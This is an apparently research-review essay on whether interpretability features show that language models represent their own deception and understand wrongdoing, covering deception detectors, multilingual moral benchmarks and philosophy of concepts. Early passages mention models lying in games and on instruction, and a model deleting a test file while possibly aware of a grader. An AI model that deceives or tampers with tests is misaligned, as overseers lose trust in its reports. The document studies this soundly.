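When a labelled feature is inactive during a lie, the label may be wrong and the model may still represent its deception elsewhere. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) provides good evidence that this can happen. It compares deception detectors that use Gemma 2 27B's activations directly with detectors that use its SAE features. The SAE versions scored about the same or slightly lower on most datasets, so the features together retain much of the information about deception, even if no single feature has a suitable label.

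In the case of the deleted test file, Anthropic found no SAE feature for awareness of being graded. Another method, which generates written explanations of the model's internal activity, suggested that the model was considering a grader on about 10% of tokens. Anthropic is inclined to trust this method and suspects that its SAEs were too small to have learned the feature, but the generated explanations could be mistaken.

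DeLeeuw and colleagues offer weaker evidence. They gave Llama models 149 prompts about insider trading and compared each feature's average activity when the model made the trade with its activity when it refused. The two groups separated clearly in their plots, but the features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions", "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns". The researchers take this as a sign of ethical decision-making, but a response that executes a trade naturally contains more trading language than one that refuses. Making an illegal trade also isn't the same as lying about it.

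If we explain every inactive deception feature by saying that its label is wrong and the real feature is elsewhere, no result could count against the claim that the model represents its deception. A model might say "I am a Snail" because it is working out what a winning player would say, without representing the statement as deceptive. The probe results make this less likely, but they would be more convincing if the same probe separated lies from true statements within each role. An edit that made impostors tell the truth but otherwise play normally would be even stronger evidence.

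None of this evidence yet connects a model's own lies with features shared across languages or media. Secret Agenda was in English, and *Lies We Can See* classes the Among Us study as text-only. *Lies We Can See* has its own version of the game, in which vision-language models can deceive through actions as well as words in a three-dimensional world, so it could be used for a test with images. Testing other languages would be simpler. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false, if it judges them fairly harmless. Researchers could give such instructions in English and Korean, with honest versions as controls, and check whether the same features distinguish lies from honest statements in both languages.

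## Whether a shared feature amounts to understanding wrongdoing

If a feature is active on covert filming in English, in Korean and in a photograph, it is tempting to conclude that the model understands what covert filming is. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The feature is active on one kind of wrongdoing in several languages and in images.
2. These inputs have no surface form in common, such as a word, a spelling or a shape.
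3. So the feature tracks something abstract.
4. So the model has the concept of that kind of wrongdoing.

The inputs can have a surface form in common, for example if the photograph contains writing that names the crime. If they have none, the feature probably tracks something abstract, since no shared word or shape could explain its activity.

Satisfying the first three steps doesn't show that the model has the concept of covert filming, because a feature for a topic can be abstract too. A feature for cameras in rented homes could also be active in both languages and on the photograph without distinguishing a crime from a security measure.

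Even if a feature did track the crime itself, the model might not have a concept of that crime. A smoke alarm tracks smoke, but few people would say it has a concept of smoke. Experiments with innocent cases can test what a feature tracks. Philosophers have written about when tracking something amounts to having a concept of it.

### The case for understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue in detail that features can amount to a kind of understanding. They start from the idea, common in philosophy, that understanding something means grasping connections. On their account, a model has conceptual understanding when it connects the varied appearances of one thing. More demanding kinds require the model to connect things into facts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge being in San Francisco, or to find the principle behind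 many facts.

The bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is their main example of conceptual understanding. They also cite a feature for eyes that is active on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the colon in ":)" and on code that draws eyes. A colon represents an eye only because of the characters around it, so the feature can't just be detecting punctuation.

Their explanation of why models form such features is especially relevant to wrongdoing. Training preserves a distinction only if it helps the model predict text. A story in which a tenant finds a camera in the smoke detector is likely to continue with disgust, a lawyer or the police, while one in which a tenant reads a notice about the camera above the front door usually isn't. A model that treated the two scenes alike would make worse predictions, so training rewards models for distinguishing them in any language with enough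 such stories.

This is a good reason to expect models to represent more than topics. But it applies to the model as a whole, and a particular SAE feature may not represent the distinction. One feature could represent cameras and another concealment, with later layers combining them. Training also gives a model little incentive to learn distinctions that rarely matter in the training text. If hardly anyone writes about openly installed cameras, treating every camera in a rented home as suspicious barely worsens the model's predictions.

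Having a concept also involves connecting it to others. Someone who doesn't know that bachelors are unmarried has not grasped the concept of a bachelor. Beckmann and Queloz argue that models make similar connections when a feature for cats activates features for mammals and fur. A concept of betrayal would presumably need connections to trust and loyalty. Claude 3.5 Haiku provides a partial example, since it links particular harms to a general feature for harmful requests, but these links lead to a refusal and may carry little information about what makes the request harmful.

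### Correlation, use and error

One objection is that any system that compresses text efficiently will develop internal variables that correlate with things in the world, and that correlating with the Golden Gate Bridge isn't enough to make a variable represent it. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a representation must also help cause the model's behaviour and explain why it succeeds. They consider the steering experiment good evidence that the bridge feature does this, because strengthening it made Claude talk about the bridge.

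However, the steered model claimed to be the bridge, so another of their examples fits the requirement better. Othello-GPT is a small language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Using probes, they could read the state of all 64 squares from its internal activity with near-perfect accuracy. When researchers edited the activity to change a piece on this internal board, the model chose moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. The edit changed what followed from the piece's position, rather than just making the model mention a piece more often.

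A similar edit for covert filming would make the model say that the tenants don't know about the openly installed camera, have grounds for complaint, and would be upset to find it.

The Othello research also shows that probing results depend heavily on which concept the researchers choose. Simple probes for black and white pieces worked badly, but probes for "mine" and "yours" worked well. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, see this as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a model. They point out that a probe for truth might instead detect what experts widely believe, because the two have the same labels in most datasets. For serious crimes, "wrong", "illegal" and "likely to cause outrage" also have nearly the same labels. To separate them, researchers would need cases such as a cruel but legal insult,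 or a harmless breach of a parking rule.

It must also be possible to apply a concept incorrectly. Some philosophers think it is enough that other people can judge the use as right or wrong. Others think an internal state must have the function of representing something. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument that training gives a model's states such functions by selecting them for their effects.

Selection may not determine which function a feature has, though. The feature's activity on the openly installed camera is an error if its function is to represent covert filming, but correct if its function is to represent cameras in rented homes. Training on text in which nearly all such cameras are hidden could have selected the feature for either function. Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem with frogs, which snap at flies but also at other small dark objects, so it is unclear whether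 their visual system is for detecting flies or small dark things.

### From a concept to a judgment

Finding an active concept in a model also doesn't show what the model believes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers need to know a system's beliefs and goals as well as which concepts or features are active. A betrayal feature could be active whether the model treats Tom as having betrayed Ana, Ana as having betrayed Tom, or the accusation as false.

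Friedman and Duede add that a model might accept something without believing it. A defence lawyer can accept a client's innocence for a trial while privately doubting it. Beliefs are relatively stable across contexts and respond to evidence, whereas acceptance can change with what is at stake. A model might treat scams as wrong when a user asks it to write one, but not when it is negotiating on a company's behalf. Researchers who measured a feature in only one of these settings would miss the difference. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to combine internal measurements with tests of behaviour across many settings.

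An objection that mainly concerns beliefs, desires and intentions has more force against the claim that a model judges scams to be wrong than against the claim that it can recognise them. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation. But according to Friedman and Duede, Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence unclear on whether models use internal representations of truth to guide their behaviour.

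Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* raises a different objection, that training preserves the statistical structure of text but loses the connection between a claim and the particular evidence for it. A tenant who says that her landlord filmed her can point to the camera, while a model has only learned how such stories usually go. This is a good reason not to treat a model as a witness, but a weaker reason to deny that it can tell covert from open filming when someone describes both, since a person can also learn that distinction from books.

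Beckmann and Queloz qualify their conclusion because models often use many mechanisms at once, and crude ones can overwhelm better ones. For example, researchers found a mechanism that follows the logical form of an argument, but models still reject some valid arguments because the premises sound absurd.

Moral verdicts could work the same way. In an invented example, a model labels a scene as wrong if its score exceeds 5. A feature for covert filming adds 4 to the hidden camera scene and 0 to the open one, while a crude association between cameras and crime adds 6 to both. The scores are 10 and 6, so the model labels both scenes as wrong, even though the covert filming feature correctly distinguishes them. Whether the model has the concept depends on whether having a concept requires using it reliably.

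### A surprise party, a stage play and a fraud

A concept of wrongdoing should at least exclude innocent cases on the same topic, respond to consent and intent, and affect the model's judgments. Lying is a useful test because the same false sentence can be harmless or criminal. Suppose someone says, "The money is still in the account," in three different scenes.

In the first, a husband has secretly spent some of the couple's savings on a surprise party for his wife, and says this when she asks. In the second, an actor playing an honest banker says it on stage about an account that doesn't exist. In the third, a financial adviser says it to a client whose savings he has stolen.

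| | Surprise party | Stage play | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the statement false? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the speaker want the listener to believe it? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the listener consent? | No, but she would probably approve later | Yes | No |
| Feature for money in accounts | Active | Active | Active |
| Feature for lying | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Feature for wrongful deception | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

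A common definition of lying is saying something you believe to be false to make someone else believe it. By this definition, the husband lies, though few people would blame him, and the actor does not. Researchers can use the play to test whether a feature tracks lying or only the topic of money, but they need the party to test whether it tracks lying in general or only wrongful deception. A label such as "deception" doesn't distinguish between these last two, so researchers need to decide which cases count as innocent before they test the feature.

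Researchers could test sensitivity to intent by changing the story so that a colleague steals the money without the adviser's knowledge, like the burglar in the story about the watch. They could test sensitivity to consent by keeping the adviser's intention to deceive but making the call an exercise in a fraud awareness course that the client has joined. A feature for lying might remain active in this version, but one for wrongful deception should not.

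The party example also needs a second version, in which the wife has told her husband that she hates surprises and that he must never touch their savings without asking. A feature for wrongful deception should be more active on this version, even though the scene still has a cake and balloons. If it isn't, the feature may just be inactive on all parties.

### Where the verdict comes from

Finally, the feature must affect whether the model says the adviser did wrong. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied how 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters produce such verdicts. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one respect, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Other pairs involved prudence, manners, artistic quality or evidence. Five annotators rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 that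 met their criteria.

In each model, the researchers identified ten attention heads (units within the attention layers) that had a large effect on moral answers. They then calculated how much of the total effect of all heads came from these ten, separately for moral pairs and for pairs about other norms. A ratio of 1 between the two shares means they are equal. The ratio was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not.

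The heads were important for moral verdicts, but almost equally important for verdicts about rudeness or carelessness. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a standard set of moral questions, removing them reduced the difference between the models' answers for acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37–39%. Removing ten random heads reduced it by only 1–3%.

The models could still tell the norms apart. When asked what kind of norm a phrase involved, they gave the highest probability to the annotators' answer 81–92% of the time. But this information had only a small influence on their verdicts. In seven of the eight models tested this way, removing or replacing a direction associated with moral words weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2–11%. The SAE features the researchers found were little help, since most responded mainly to the word "morally".

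A feature could therefore strongly affect whether the model condemns the adviser without being specific to wrongdoing, because it might also affect whether the model calls the actor's performance poor. To rule this out, researchers should check that editing the feature changes the model's use of "wrong" more than its use of "rude" or "badly acted".

The models may still have a concept of wrongdoing. Liga and colleagues note that psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgment or apply a general one to moral questions. If people can have moral concepts without a separate capacity for moral judgment, models could too.

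### The same dilemma in six languages

If a model had a single concept of wrongdoing for all languages, one might expect it to reach the same verdict in each. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Its latest version covers 13 open models and four benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, including ETHICS, were originally in English, and one was in Chinese. The fourth, UNIMORAL, has dilemmas and human judgments collected separately in each language.

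On the English benchmarks, the models' verdicts in English differed from their verdicts in Spanish in 18% of cases, in Russian in 20% and in Chinese in 21%. Translation errors probably don't explain all of these differences. Native speakers helped to choose the translation system, and the translations of each scenario had similar embeddings. However, a translation that changed "with her permission" to "without her permission" could reverse the correct verdict and still have a similar embedding.

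Agreement with human judgments also varied by language. On UNIMORAL, the researchers measured it with weighted F1, which has a maximum of 1:

| Language | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Translation can't explain these differences, since each language has its own material, but the dilemmas may be harder in some languages than in others. The Hindi score of 0.32 is also suspiciously low. Guessing would score around 0.5 if the two possible answers are about equally common, so the score suggests a problem such as unusable answers or a strong bias towards one option. That would be a failure to do the task rather than a different view of right and wrong.

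The models' explanations were more alike across languages than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues had another model analyse the explanations from Qwen3.5-27B, the best performer overall. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for well-being, was the most prominent ethical framework in every language except Hindi, where duties and rules were more prominent. The explanations also followed similar steps, such as identifying the problem and applying a principle.

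Some of this similarity may come from the prompts, which often told the model which ethical approach to use in every language. An explanation may also leave out what produced the verdict. The similarity is therefore weaker evidence of a shared moral concept than it first appears.

One published example shows that it can be hard to interpret a difference between a model's verdicts in different languages. In the scenario, someone stops exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking herself. The model judged this reasonable in English, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, but unreasonable in Arabic. Its Arabic explanation was that the trainer could no longer train effectively, so there was no point in continuing with her. That would be a reason to stop, so the model may have misread what it was judging. The Russian answer agreed with the English one but suggested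 that the trainer was inefficient, so the same verdict doesn't guarantee the same reasoning.

People can share a concept and still reach different verdicts about particular cases. Two people who share the concept of theft may disagree about whether downloading a film is theft, or whether it is wrong to steal medicine for a dying child. They can disagree about these cases only because they mean roughly the same thing by "theft". But someone who saw nothing resembling theft in an ordinary burglary would probably not have the concept.

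It therefore matters which scenarios produce different verdicts. MoralExceptQA, one of the English benchmarks, records the proportion of people who found each action acceptable, although Farid and colleagues rounded this to yes or no. The original proportions could separate clear cases from disputed ones. If a model's English and Arabic verdicts differed on 2% of the scenarios where nearly everyone agreed and 40% of those that split people evenly, that would suggest a shared concept with disagreement about hard cases. If they differed on 20% of both, language would be changing the verdict even in clear cases, which would count against a shared concept, or at least against a shared ability to apply it.

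People's verdicts can also depend on the language of the question. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) asked bilingual people whether they would kill one man to save five. According to Discover's *Using a Foreign Language Could Affect Moral Judgement*, 20% said they would push him off a footbridge when they read the dilemma in their native language, compared with 33% in a foreign one. The effect remained when the researchers assigned the language at random, according to the University of Chicago's *Using a foreign language changes moral decisions*. Costa and colleagues attribute it to a weaker emotional response in a foreign language. The difference in verdicts doesn't imply that these people have a different concept of killing in each language.

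The cause may be different in a model, which could have learned a distinction well in English and badly in Hindi. Farid and colleagues examined answers and training text but not internal features, so their results can't show where in the model the languages diverge. Researchers could measure how active a shared harm feature is on scenarios that the model judges differently in English and Arabic. If the feature were equally active in both, the difference would probably come from how the model uses it or from other information that affects the verdict. If it were active only in English, the model might be failing to recognise the wrongdoing in Arabic or representing it with a different feature.
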